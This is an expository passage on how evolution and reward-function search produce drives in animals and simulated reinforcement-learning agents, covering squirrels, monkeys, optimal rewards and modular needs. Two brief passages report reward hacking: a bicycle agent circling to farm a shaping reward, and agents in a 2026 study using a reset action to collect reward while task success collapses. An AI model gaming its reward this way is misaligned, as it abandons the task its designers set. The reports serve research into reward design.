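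Some evidence goes against that prediction. Anderson and colleagues mention an experiment by Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) in which people in five countries gave up money for status in the form of applause. The applause brought no material benefit, so the result is better evidence for a drive than the surveys are. It is not decisive, though, because applause and respect have usually come with real benefits since childhood. They could have become secondary rewards, which would stay appealing through a short experiment. People's willingness to pay also differed between countries, which could reflect different experiences of what applause leads to, or a drive whose strength depends on culture.

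A survey of 1,500 office workers is more ambiguous. Seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a more impressive job title, but most also believed that other people judged them by their title. Some may therefore have expected the title to be worth more than the rise.

### What monkeys pay to see

Experimenters can measure how much juice a monkey will give up to see a picture of another monkey. In *Monkeys Pay Per View*, Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) tested four male rhesus macaques, which were thirsty because the experimenters controlled their access to fluid. A monkey chose between two targets by looking at one. One target gave only juice. The other gave juice and briefly showed a picture, which could be the face of a familiar monkey, a female's hindquarters or a plain grey square.

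The experimenters varied the juice from both targets until a monkey chose each equally often. If it accepted less juice with a picture, the difference showed how much it would give up to look. The monkeys gave up juice to see the hindquarters and the faces of high-status monkeys, but they needed extra juice to look at low-status faces. The gap between high- and low-status faces was about 10 per cent of the average amount of juice on offer, or about 15 milliseconds of flow if each target opened the juice valve for 150 milliseconds on average. Judging by their other choices, the monkeys would have noticed a juice difference of that size about 70 per cent of the time.

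All four monkeys showed the same pattern, although two were high in status and two were low. In the larger experiment, they valued high-status males' faces more than low-status males' faces, so they weren't just choosing to look at males. Brightness, contrast and redness did not explain the choices either. However, once the pictures appeared, the monkeys looked at high- and low-status faces for about the same time, perhaps because a long stare is a threat among macaques.

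The experiment measured what a monkey would give up to look at a high-ranking individual, not what it would give up to become one. Deaner and colleagues interpret the monkeys' choices as evidence that they value social information. Powerful males strongly affect what other males can safely do, so watching them is useful. This makes the experiment more like the studies of curiosity than like evidence of a drive for rank. The pictures had no practical use in the laboratory, but the monkeys had lived with others for years and could have learned that watching powerful neighbours helped them avoid trouble.

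### Keeping up with the neighbours

The behaviour of others can also reveal something about a shared environment, so selection might make an animal care what its neighbours have. Rayo and Robson extend their model of inherited and local information to show how. In the extended model, two individuals choose one after the other. Each has its own information about local conditions, and the second can see the first's choice but not the information behind it.

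Suppose two squirrels are deciding how many nuts to store for the same winter, with fitness depending on the number as in the earlier example of a single squirrel. The inherited reading is again s, the first squirrel's own reading is t₁ and the second's is t₂. This time all the readings are equally precise. The best choice for the first squirrel is the average of the two readings available to it:

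x₁ = (s + t₁)/2.

If the second squirrel knew all three readings, it should store their average, (s + t₁ + t₂)/3. It can't observe s or t₁, but the first squirrel's choice reveals their sum, because s + t₁ = 2x₁. The best choice for the second squirrel is therefore

x₂ = (2x₁ + t₂)/3.

The second squirrel should add two nuts to its store for every three that the first adds. If s = 10, t₁ = 16 and t₂ = 7, the first stores 13 nuts and the second stores 11. If the first squirrel's own reading, t₁, had been 22, it would have stored 16 nuts and the second 13.

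The second squirrel doesn't have to do this calculation. Rayo and Robson show that it will choose correctly if its utility is

U₂ = y₂ − 2(x₂ − x₁)²,

where y₂ is its number of offspring. The extra term makes it dislike having a different number of nuts from its neighbour. An observer would see a squirrel that cared about its neighbour's store for no apparent reason, although the neighbour's nuts have no direct effect on its offspring.

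With other variances, the second squirrel's response lies between one half and one, and rises as the inherited information becomes more precise. Rayo and Robson connect this to an experiment in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes after watching another monkey react with fear, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. Evolution has had far more information about snakes than about flowers. But this result concerns the response to visible behaviour. More precise inherited information also makes the first individual pay less attention to its own reading, so what it has noticed has less influence on the second.

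In Samuelson's earlier model of relative consumption (2004), other people's consumption also matters only because it carries information about the environment. According to Rayo and Robson, the model has no inherited information. Instead, concern with others' consumption compensates for individuals' misjudgment of how reliable their own information is compared with other people's.

Rayo and Robson's example explains conformity, although they present it as an account of concern with status. The penalty in U₂ depends on the size of the gap between the two squirrels' stores, not its direction. If the neighbour has 10 nuts, storing 13 incurs the same penalty as storing 7. If the neighbour cuts its store from 13 nuts to 10, the second squirrel should cut its own from 11 to 9. An animal that wanted to have more than its neighbour would have no reason to do that, because keeping its 11 nuts would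 put it ahead.

Their main model could produce a drive to outrank others in a different way. Selection would supply the information that rank tends to increase reproduction, and the individual would judge which rivals it could beat. The same reasoning explains a drive for food, and the primate data suggest that the inherited information would often be correct. But the reasoning shows only that such a drive would be useful, not that primates have one.

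### Why the case for a drive is weakest for rank

Squirrels reared alone buried the first nuts they were given, and monkeys kept looking for new patterns that never brought them extra juice. The studies of rank include no equally clear case of an animal seeking rank before it could have learned the benefits or after they had gone. The best human evidence is that people paid for applause, but those people already had long experience of what respect can bring.

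An animal can also learn to value rank more easily than a winter store. A squirrel may wait 120 days to eat a buried nut, but a monkey that drives another away from a fig can eat the fig at once. An animal without any drive for rank could learn from many such meals that being feared gets it food, and high rank would then be a secondary reward. A built-in drive would still help a young male that had to risk its first fights before getting any of the benefits.

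A more direct test would be to keep monkeys in a group where food, mates and safety did not depend on rank, long enough for any value they had learned to place on rank to fade. If high-ranking animals still fought to keep their position, and young ones raised in the group fought to gain it, their behavior would be hard to explain with the economic account.

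## Simulated foragers with selected reward functions

Researchers cannot rerun the evolution of squirrels with a different reward for burying nuts, but they can test different rewards in a computer simulation. They can give the same learning agent thousands of different reward functions, let it live a life with each, and see which one leads to the highest fitness. If that function rewards something that does not itself add to fitness, selection in the simulated world would favour a drive for it.

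### The optimal reward problem

Finding the winner is known as the optimal reward problem. Singh and colleagues define the best reward function, r*, as

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)].

The history h is everything the agent observes and does in one life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The expression ⟨A(r), M⟩ means that the agent A lives in the environment M and learns from the reward function r. P gives the probability that the agent is born into each environment. One E averages over environments, and the other averages over the lives an agent might lead in each. The reward function r* is the one in the set R that gives this particular agent the highest average fitness over the environments it might face.

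The formula contains one search inside another. The outer search represents natural selection by trying reward functions and comparing the fitness they produce. The inner search takes place within each life, as the agent looks for behaviour that brings reward, without considering its fitness. The reward function can therefore encode facts that hold in every environment, such as that food is in boxes, while the agent's value function encodes facts about its own environment, such as which corners the boxes are in. Rayo and Robson separated inherited information from local information in much the same way.

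The set R includes the reward function that simply translates fitness into reward, so the best reward function in R can't do worse than that one. The experiments can show whether another reward function does better, by how much, and what it rewards.

### Drinking in order to eat

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) begins with an agent on a 6-by-6 grid that has food in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between environments. The agent's fitness rises only when it eats, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step.

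The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one also penalised thirst. An agent rewarded only for food could learn in time that water leads to food, which would make water a secondary reward, but the built-in penalty saved some of that learning time.

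The penalty improved on the food-only reward only when its size fell within a fairly narrow range. Some reward functions gave so much reward for not being thirsty that the agent drank when it should have been eating.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with simulated evolution of reward formulas. The evolutionary search found a better reward function than the exhaustive search, partly because it could use values between the fixed ones on the list. Adding irrelevant variables, which it had to exclude from the formulas, slowed it only a little.

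### Opening empty boxes

The boxes experiment by Singh and colleagues uses the same grid, with a closed box in each of two corners. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent can eat the food only during the half-open step, because after that the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step, and a closed box always contains food. Each meal adds one to fitness.

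The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of the two boxes but not on where the agent was. In one version of the experiment, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward functions were as follows:

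| Situation | Food all life | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

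When food was available throughout life, the agent received a positive reward for getting a box half-open, whether or not it went on to eat. When food was available only in the second half of life, opening a box brought a smaller penalty than doing anything else while hungry. For an agent that never stops acting, this has the same effect as a bonus of 0.04, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

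It can change how the agent explores, though. The agent's estimates start close to zero, so if every hungry step brings a slightly negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it tries everything. Singh and colleagues' best food-only reward function also had a small penalty for being hungry, but it still did worse than their best reward function overall.

With the food-only reward, the agent mostly waited beside one box until it closed, then opened it and ate. With the best reward function, the agent went back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. This brought in more food because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and going from one box to the other takes fewer.

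When the boxes were empty for the first half of life, a food-only reward gave the agent no reason to prefer one action to another during those 10,000 steps. The agent with the best reward function spent them opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it had already learned the way to both boxes and began eating at close to its full rate, while the food-only agent still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

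This agent has a drive to open boxes, by the tests applied to animals earlier. It starts opening them before it could have learned what they are good for, and it continues for half its lifetime without any benefit. The drive also had to be the right strength. Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often than the best one did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

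Two choices by Singh and colleagues made this result more likely. The reward functions could refer to little except hunger and boxes, so any drive that emerged had to concern boxes. They also set the rate at which boxes closed so that the foragers would benefit from running between them. The experiment shows that selection can favour a reward for something useful only as a means, but not how often it would do so in a world not designed for the purpose.

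### Searching for a hidden worm

In the second experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent is limited by poor memory rather than by too little time to learn. Three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, meet at one end. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, another appears at the far end of one of the other two. The agent sees the worm only when they are on the same square.

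The agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, with no limit on how far ahead it looks. But it treats what it currently sees as the complete state of the world, so it doesn't remember which corridors it has searched since its last meal. The reward functions in the search could reward the agent for having just eaten and for taking actions it had not taken recently. If the agent last took a given action on its current square c steps ago, the recency part of the reward for taking it again is proportional to 1 − 1/c. The best reward function gave eating a weight of 0.147 and recency a weight of 0.989.

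| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Eating and recency | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food in places where it had found food before, so the agent got stuck there. The recency reward made it leave and search the corridors in turn.

The agent ate so much, despite its small weight on eating, because almost any action it hasn't taken lately brings a similar recency reward. Repeating an action last taken 20 steps ago brings a recency reward of 0.989 × (1 − 1/20) ≈ 0.94, over six times the 0.147 for eating a worm. But repeating one last taken 40 steps ago brings 0.96, only 0.02 more. So when the agent finds a worm, the extra 0.147 is enough to make it eat.

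This reward also differs from the novelty bonus that fades as a bird gets to know a bush. This reward recovers whenever the agent goes a while without taking a particular action, so the agent explores for its whole life. It should keep exploring in this world because the worm never stops moving.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same forager for 200,000 steps and compared it with an agent that kept track of which corridors it had searched. The forager with the recency reward ate a worm every 13 steps on average, and the agent with the better memory ate one every 9. The drive made up for most of what the forager lost by forgetting.

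### How far ahead the agent can plan

Sorg and colleagues then varied how far ahead the agent could plan. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm from anywhere, so that limited planning was its only handicap. For every planning depth from 0 to 9 steps, they searched for the best combination of eating and recency rewards.

An agent that looks four steps ahead and is rewarded only for eating can plan a route to a worm two moves away. If the worm is too far away to reach in four steps, none of the agent's plans earns a reward, so it chooses among them at random. A recency reward rewards the agent for moving to squares it hasn't visited lately, so it eventually comes within range of the worm.

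At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so it acts at random whatever its reward function. At depth 8 it can plan its way to the worm from any square. The longest trip, from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, takes six moves, then the agent has to eat, and the reward arrives on the following step. From this depth on, rewarding only eating leads to the best possible behaviour, so the added reward brings no benefit. At the depths in between, the added reward helped a great deal. At some of them, the agent with the added reward did at least as well as a food-only agent that could plan two steps further.

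### Fear of places the agent does not understand

Sorg and colleagues ran three more experiments on agents with other handicaps. In one, the shortest path between two feeding places went through a dark room of two squares that the agent could not tell apart. When it was rewarded only for food, the agent kept entering the room and coming back out on the side it had entered, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

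The reward functions in the search could now also reward or penalise the agent for being in places where its predictions had recently been wrong. The best one penalised such places heavily and gave a small bonus for actions the agent had seldom tried, so that it would learn about its world. With this reward function, the agent took the longer route.

In another world, a fan blew the agent away from the food whenever it took the short route, and the agent's model could not represent the connection between the wind and the food's position. Sorg and colleagues also tested each world's best reward function in the other world.

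| Reward function | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Food only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best possible by the long way round | 90.3 | 82.6 |

An aversion selected in one world worked almost as well in the other, although the agent's model failed for a different reason in each. The aversion compensated for a weakness the agent had in both worlds. This is some evidence that a drive can be useful outside the environment where it evolved, as long as the animal still has the same weakness.

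The last experiment used a standard task that the researchers had not designed, in which the agent must swing up a two-part arm by applying force at the middle joint. The agent judged the arm's position by dividing the possible positions into coarse or fine blocks. A reward for the height of the tip sped up learning at every level of detail except the coarsest, where the agent's estimates were too crude to use the reward.

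### A life too short to learn to fish

An agent's lifespan also limits what it can learn. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A fish is worth 25 times as much as a worm, but to catch one the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. The agent can easily learn to eat worms, but it needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

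Sorg searched for the best reward function for lives of different lengths. In lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best one led the agent to live on worms, and in lives of 26,000 steps or more it led the agent to fish. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but too little time to benefit from it. For these lives, the best reward function made worms very rewarding and fish very unpleasant, the reverse of their value to fitness. In longer lives, it made fish rewarding and worms unpleasant, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait.

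Sorg compared this with the best reward function that kept fish and worms at their true relative value. With that function, learning to fish was not worthwhile in a life shorter than about 40,000 steps. An animal's distaste for a food is thus poor evidence that the food is bad for it, since the distaste may have evolved only because its ancestors seldom lived long enough to become good at getting that food.

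In all these searches, each reward function stays the same from birth to death. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find how the weight on rewards such as novelty should change during training.

### Would less limited agents need fewer drives?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from any reward other than fitness, and that other rewards can help less as agents become less limited. The first claim is nearly true by definition, as Sorg's thesis makes clear. An unlimited agent rewarded for fitness already achieves the highest fitness possible in its world, so no other reward could improve on it. Samuelson and Swinkels reached the same conclusion for an agent that fully understands its world.

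The claim about what happens before that point is less secure. In the planning-depth experiment, the benefit of an added reward was zero at depth 0, rose, and fell back to zero at depth 8. Making a very limited agent somewhat less limited therefore increased the benefit, and only later improvements reduced it. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limits.

An agent's ability at one thing doesn't show how much it needs drives, because it may still be limited in another way. The forager that ate about one worm in 10,000 steps could plan any number of steps ahead, but planning didn't help it because it forgot where it had been. It gained more from an added reward than any other agent in these experiments.

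In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, meaning that helpful reward functions exist. Five small experiments are enough to establish this, because one clear case refutes the view that an agent always does best with its designer's goal as its own. The experiments provide several such cases, with different handicaps, and also support the idea that the useful reward depends on the handicap.

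The experiments give much less evidence about how common such cases are. The researchers built four of the five worlds to expose a particular weakness, and they offered the search a reward that they expected to compensate for it. They compared each agent with the same agent under a different reward function, rather than with the best agent they could have built with the same computing power. The comparison also leaves out the computing power used in the search. To find the reward function for the boxes, the researchers tried 54,000 candidates, each in many simulated lives. Natural selection does a similar search over many generations, but an engineer might prefer to use the computing power for a better planner.

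Only the planning-depth experiment reduced a handicap until it disappeared, and its world had nine squares. That experiment doesn't show how quickly the benefit would shrink in a richer world, where no agent can plan everything.

### Shaping rewards

Engineers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, but this can go wrong. Sorg's thesis describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

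Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state, and the best policy is the one that brings the most reward in the long run. Suppose that a designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and that for every move from s to s′ the agent receives an extra reward of

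γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This addition, known as a potential-based shaping reward, leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potentials are. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition of another form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The cyclist shows why it works. If the potential rises by 1 for each metre nearer the goal, and there is no discounting, the cyclist gains 1 for each metre towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre away, so a full circle brings nothing. But the agent gets the reward for opening a box every time it opens one and doesn't lose it when the box closes, which is why too large a reward could keep agents from eating.

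Shaping rewards also lose their influence. Singh and colleagues explain that giving a learner like theirs a shaping reward is equivalent to starting it with different estimates in its value function, which experience gradually replaces. A squirrel with a shaping reward for burying nuts would be like one born expecting a benefit from burying them. If the benefit never came, it would eventually stop, whereas a squirrel with a drive would continue because burying would still be rewarding. Given enough time, a drive can therefore be distinguished from a shaping reward by whether the behavior persists without benefit. The agent with empty boxes needed a reward that would last for 10,000 steps, and a shaping reward might have worn off before the food arrived.

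The guarantee may have little value for an agent that will never find the best policy, and it can even be a drawback. The forager with the poor memory was stuck because it was already following the best policy according to its own model. It needed a reward that would change its behaviour permanently. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers a way to convert any added reward into a shaping reward, so that an agent that has found an optimal policy can't exploit it. This conversion protects the designer's goal, but it removes the lasting change in behaviour that helped the forager.

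### Scoring the end of a plan

Another remedy for an agent that can't plan far enough is to score the state in which each of its plans ends, as Deep Blue scored positions a few moves ahead. Robson likened a drive for food to the score for a chess piece. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, examined how similar rewards and these end-state scores are.

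They proved that scoring the end of a plan is equivalent to adding a shaping reward. When an agent adds up shaping rewards along a plan of H steps, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0).

All of the agent's plans start from the same state, s_0, so only the final state, s_H, makes a difference. Rewards in general can also depend on what happens along the way. Suppose a chess program captures a queen and then loses its own. This is an even exchange if the program is scored on the pieces left at the end, but a reward for capturing queens would add credit for the capture and subtract nothing for the loss. A drive is more like the reward for captures, so Robson's comparison holds only in part.

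An agent whose only defect is a short planning horizon would choose as well as one that planned forever if it knew how much future reward to expect after each plan ends. The food-only agents in the planning-depth experiment had no such estimate. The experiment shows that a recency reward helps a short-sighted planner that lacks one, but a good enough estimate of the future reward from each final square would have worked at least as well.

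Rewards work better than scores added at the end of a plan when the agent also makes mistakes in the middle of its plans. Sorg and colleagues tested this in small mazes with eight pits, in which the agent sometimes slipped sideways. To save computation, the agent considered only two randomly drawn outcomes of each action. This made its estimates noisy at every step of a plan, and a score at the end could not correct earlier errors. They used a gradient method to adjust both the rewards and the end scores while the agent acted. The rewards led to better results at each planning depth and came close to the best possible behaviour.

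With exact scores for the final states, an agent that planned three steps ahead did worse than one that planned a single step, because more errors accumulated over the longer plans. Real animals surely make mistakes throughout their plans, so drives can still be useful even to an animal that judges its prospects very well.

### A selected drive meets a shortcut

The agents in these early experiments were very simple. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, instead used neural networks that learned to get through rooms with keys and locked doors. Each candidate reward function gave the agent four needs: one relieved by seeing a new view, one by picking something up, one by dropping something, and one by opening or closing a door or opening a box. A search set how much each need mattered, how much one event relieved it, and how quickly it came back. The search covered 240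 candidates and took 1,560 training runs.

The selected reward function gave reward for the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each attempt at the task. Only the need for new views returned during the attempt, so an agent could not get more reward by picking up the same key again and again.

Metoyer then tested the selected drives on a task that had played no part in the search, and they still helped. The average success rate over the whole of training was 46 per cent with the selected drives, 6 per cent with a simple novelty bonus and 0.4 per cent with a reward for the task alone. A reward in which Metoyer had specified which key and door events mattered did better, at 77 per cent.

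For the final test, Metoyer added an action, absent during the search, that reset all the needs to zero and so gave the agent the whole reward for relieving them at once. On a task where agents with the drives had succeeded 83 per cent of the time on average, the success rate fell to 14 per cent, about half that of agents with no drives. The agents with drives still collected almost all the reward that their needs could provide.

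## Why there are many drives and not one

Metoyer designed the agents in the experiment to have four separate needs. A squirrel's drives are separate too, though nobody designed them, and hunger can draw it towards the oak while thirst draws it towards the stream. Wanting food and water for their own sake is useful, but that doesn't explain why the drives are separate. Selection could in principle have produced a single motivation to improve the animal's overall condition, which would weigh food, water and information together. The explanations of why there are several drives, like the earlier explanations of why there are drives at all, start from what animals can't do.

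### The size of the calculation

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best structure for a system with a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. Parts of a brain can therefore evolve to favour different actions even if selection acts only on the whole animal.

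Limited brain capacity could favor separate drives. Suppose a squirrel must choose between the nearest food and the nearest water using four readings: its hunger, its thirst, the distance to the food and the distance to the water. If each reading has ten levels, a table giving the best choice for every combination needs 10⁴ = 10,000 entries. The squirrel could instead use two tables of 100 entries each, one that scores eating from hunger and the distance to food, and one that scores drinking from thirst and the distance to water. It would then do whichever scores higher.

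If the brain has room for only 200 entries, a single table can distinguish three or four levels of each reading, while separate tables can distinguish all ten. Separate tables also lead to the right choice every time, provided that the benefit of eating doesn't depend on thirst and the benefit of drinking doesn't depend on hunger. In that case, the best brain of this size has one part that ignores thirst and another that ignores hunger. When the squirrel is short of both food and water, the two parts can favour different actions.

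The separate tables would make mistakes if the needs interacted, as they did for Singh and colleagues' agent, which could not eat while thirsty. A coarse table covering both needs might then do better. Livnat and Pippenger's result is about what can be optimal, and it doesn't imply that every small brain should be divided or that the divisions should correspond to hunger, curiosity and ambition.

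A brain with separate systems also has to divide its energy among them. *Resource allocation in the brain* models a coordinator that divides limited resources between brain systems, each of which has private information about how much its task requires. In this model, the best rule caps each system's share and lowers the cap as the other system's demand rises.

### One learner for each need

Separate parts may also help an animal learn. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of artificial learner in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The learner had to raise its internal level of each resource to 5 and keep it there. Each level started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step, and rose by the amount of that resource at the learner's location. Staying in one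 corner would restore one level while the others fell. The learner saw only the nine squares around it and lived for 30,000 steps.

One kind of learner received a single reward for all four needs. If g₁ to g₄ are the distances of the four levels from 5, its overall need was

D = √(g₁⁴ + g₂⁴ + g₃⁴ + g₄⁴),

and its reward at each step was the fall in D. The other kind consisted of four modules, each a Q-learner rewarded for only one need. For a single need, the same formula reduces to g². The program added up the modules' estimates of future reward for each possible move and usually took the move with the highest total. Both kinds of learner had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

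The single learner could bring all four levels close to their targets, but it did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start. The modular learner did at least as well as the best single learners, even though only 1 per cent of its moves were random from the start. It also reached stable levels sooner.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the modules produces exploration. When the module for one resource leads the learner to that resource's corner, the other three modules learn about a place they would not have led it to. An animal with several needs might therefore depend less on a separate bonus for novelty.

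Halfway through the learners' lives, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value they had never encountered. The single learner then controlled the other three levels less well and did not clearly recover, while the modular learner kept them steady. But the reward formula may explain much of this difference. The fixed level was 15 away from its target, so it added 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Before the change, if all the other levels were on target, moving one level from 2 away to 1 away would have given the single learner a reward of √16 − √1 = 3. Afterwards, the same move gave √50,641 − √50,626, or about 0.03.

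The module responsible for that level still received a reward of 3, but so would a single learner rewarded for the fall in g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + g₄². A comparison with that learner would give a better idea of how much the separate modules helped.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg et al., 2023) extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to and coped with changes in their surroundings. They also kept balancing their needs well as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute the agents' ability to handle change and additional needs to exploration and to more efficient representation, which is also the advantage of the squirrel's two tables.

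A single learner can be enough when there are few needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes one that managed two resources, guided only by signals of its internal state.

Adding up separate estimates can also lead to worse choices, because each Q-learner estimates future reward as if it would choose every later action itself. Suppose one path leads to a fork from which a squirrel can reach either nuts worth 9 or a stream worth 9 before dark, but not both. Another path leads to berries worth 6 as food and 6 as drink. The food module values the fork at 9 for the nuts, and the water module values it at 9 for the stream. The fork's total is 18 and the berries' is 12, so the squirrel goes to the fork and gets only 9. A single learner could learn that the fork is worth 9 and choose the berries.

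### Parts that can change separately

Selection can adjust separate drives more easily because a mutation can change one without changing the other. Suppose winters have turned mild, and a squirrel's drive to store nuts is now 2 units too strong, while its drive to explore is just right. If the loss of fitness is the sum of the squared errors, the loss is 2² + 0² = 4. If different genes set the two strengths, mutations that weaken only the drive to store can remove the whole loss. If the same genes set both, and mutations change both by the same amount, the smallest possible loss comes from weakening each drive by 1, which leaves 1² + 1² = 2.

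Real drives can be separate in this way. In hamsters, neuropeptide Y affects eating through one receptor and hoarding through another, so a mutation affecting the second receptor could change hoarding with little effect on eating.

Separate parts also limit the damage from harmful mutations. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on how selection might produce several agents within one system, gives the example of an animal that always needs food but only sometimes faces predators. A separate system for hiding may be easier to evolve than a single system for both feeding and hiding, and a mutation that harms only one of these abilities is less disastrous than a mutation that harms both. The essay is speculative, but an economic model supports the point about mutations.

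*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two model brains. In the unitary brain, every part is connected to every other, so every harmful mutation affects behaviour. In the modular brain, two advisory modules each propose an action, and a third module selects the proposal closest to its own. The number of mutations that affect behaviour is then at most the number in the worst-affected module. If each of the three modules has one harmful mutation, all three affect behaviour in the unitary brain, but at most one does in the modular brain.

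Bisin and Iantchev proved that, in a stable environment, a population with modular brains grows faster in the long run than one with unified brains, even if both kinds of brain use the same amount of energy. Conflict between the modules persists. Ely's kludges compensate for a design flaw, but here the modules could merge. Selection would eliminate merged brains because they would be more vulnerable.

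The result follows fairly directly from the assumption about which mutations matter, so its relevance depends on whether real brains are connected as the model's modules are. The two advisory modules also advise on the same decision, whereas hunger and curiosity favour different goods. The model is better evidence for loose connections in general than for any particular set of drives.

When the environment fluctuates, the unitary brain can have the advantage of responding more precisely, but the modular brain still does better if its precision is above a critical level. Conflict can then be useful in itself, because it makes animals in the same situation behave differently, so they will not all make the same mistake if the environment has changed without their detecting it.

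Some biologists, including William Hamilton, Robert Trivers and David Haig, have suggested that inner conflict can also come from conflict between an individual's own genes. Suppose a man can help his half-sister by the same mother, and that doing so harms him by C and benefits her by B. A gene he inherited from his mother has an even chance of being in his half-sister too, so it gains on average if B is greater than 2C. A gene he inherited from his father gains nothing from the help, however large B is.

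Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, accepts that genes conflict in this way but denies that this predicts inconsistent behaviour. He also thinks the conflict is unlikely to produce separate inner agents for the mother's and father's genes. He finds it more plausible that the brain already divides its work between systems, and that genes with opposed interests influence different ones. On that view, conflict between genes would use the existing division but would not explain how it arose.

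### One body and a common scale

An animal's drives all have to share one body. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, imagines an animal with a separate appendage for every activity, such as drinking, eating and scratching its head. It would have to be enormous, and it would rarely use many of its parts. Real animals use the same limbs for many purposes, so a dog can't walk and scratch at the same time. Its nervous system has to select which movement the muscles make. In 1906 Charles Sherrington called the last point where this selection can happen the "final common path".

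The choice is difficult because actions have many kinds of benefits and drawbacks. Going to the stream brings water but no mate, takes time and energy, and may be dangerous. Spurrett argues that animals solve this problem of allocating capacities with incompatible uses by having preferences, which he defines as states that rank the available actions according to the animal's condition and surroundings. Weighing food against water or safety requires a common scale, and experiments on eye movements provide some evidence of one. The eyes can move to only one target at a time, and activity in the brain's map of possible targets was correlated with the value the animal had learned to expect from each.

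A common scale doesn't require the drives to merge. Suppose a squirrel is 4 units short of food and 4 units short of water, and the strength of each drive is the square of the shortage, as in Dulberg and colleagues' modules. Hunger and thirst then both have a strength of 16. The squirrel can go to one of three places:

| Place | What it supplies | Fall in hunger | Fall in thirst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
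| Oak | 2 units of food | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Stream | 2 units of water | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Berry bush | 1 unit of each | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Drinking doesn't reduce the squirrel's hunger, and the two drives rank the oak and the stream in opposite orders. But their values can be added, and the berry bush has the highest total, so the squirrel goes there even though neither drive ranks it first. If a hawk is hunting near the bush and the danger subtracts 3 on the same scale, the bush's total falls to 11 and the squirrel goes elsewhere. If thirst kills sooner than hunger, selection can also make thirst count double, and then the stream scores 24 and the bush 21.

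Some animals resolve conflicts between drives without comparing values. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including the eggs of other slugs. While a slug is laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that inhibits its mouth movements, which is enough to stop it from eating them.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that many animals need little more than a built-in ranking of drives. Spurrett criticises this view in *The Natural History of Desire*. If the squirrel's ranking always put thirst first, the squirrel would go to the stream even when it was only slightly thirsty but close to starving. A fixed ranking would also give it no reason to choose the bush, because the bush is never the best place to meet the need ranked first.

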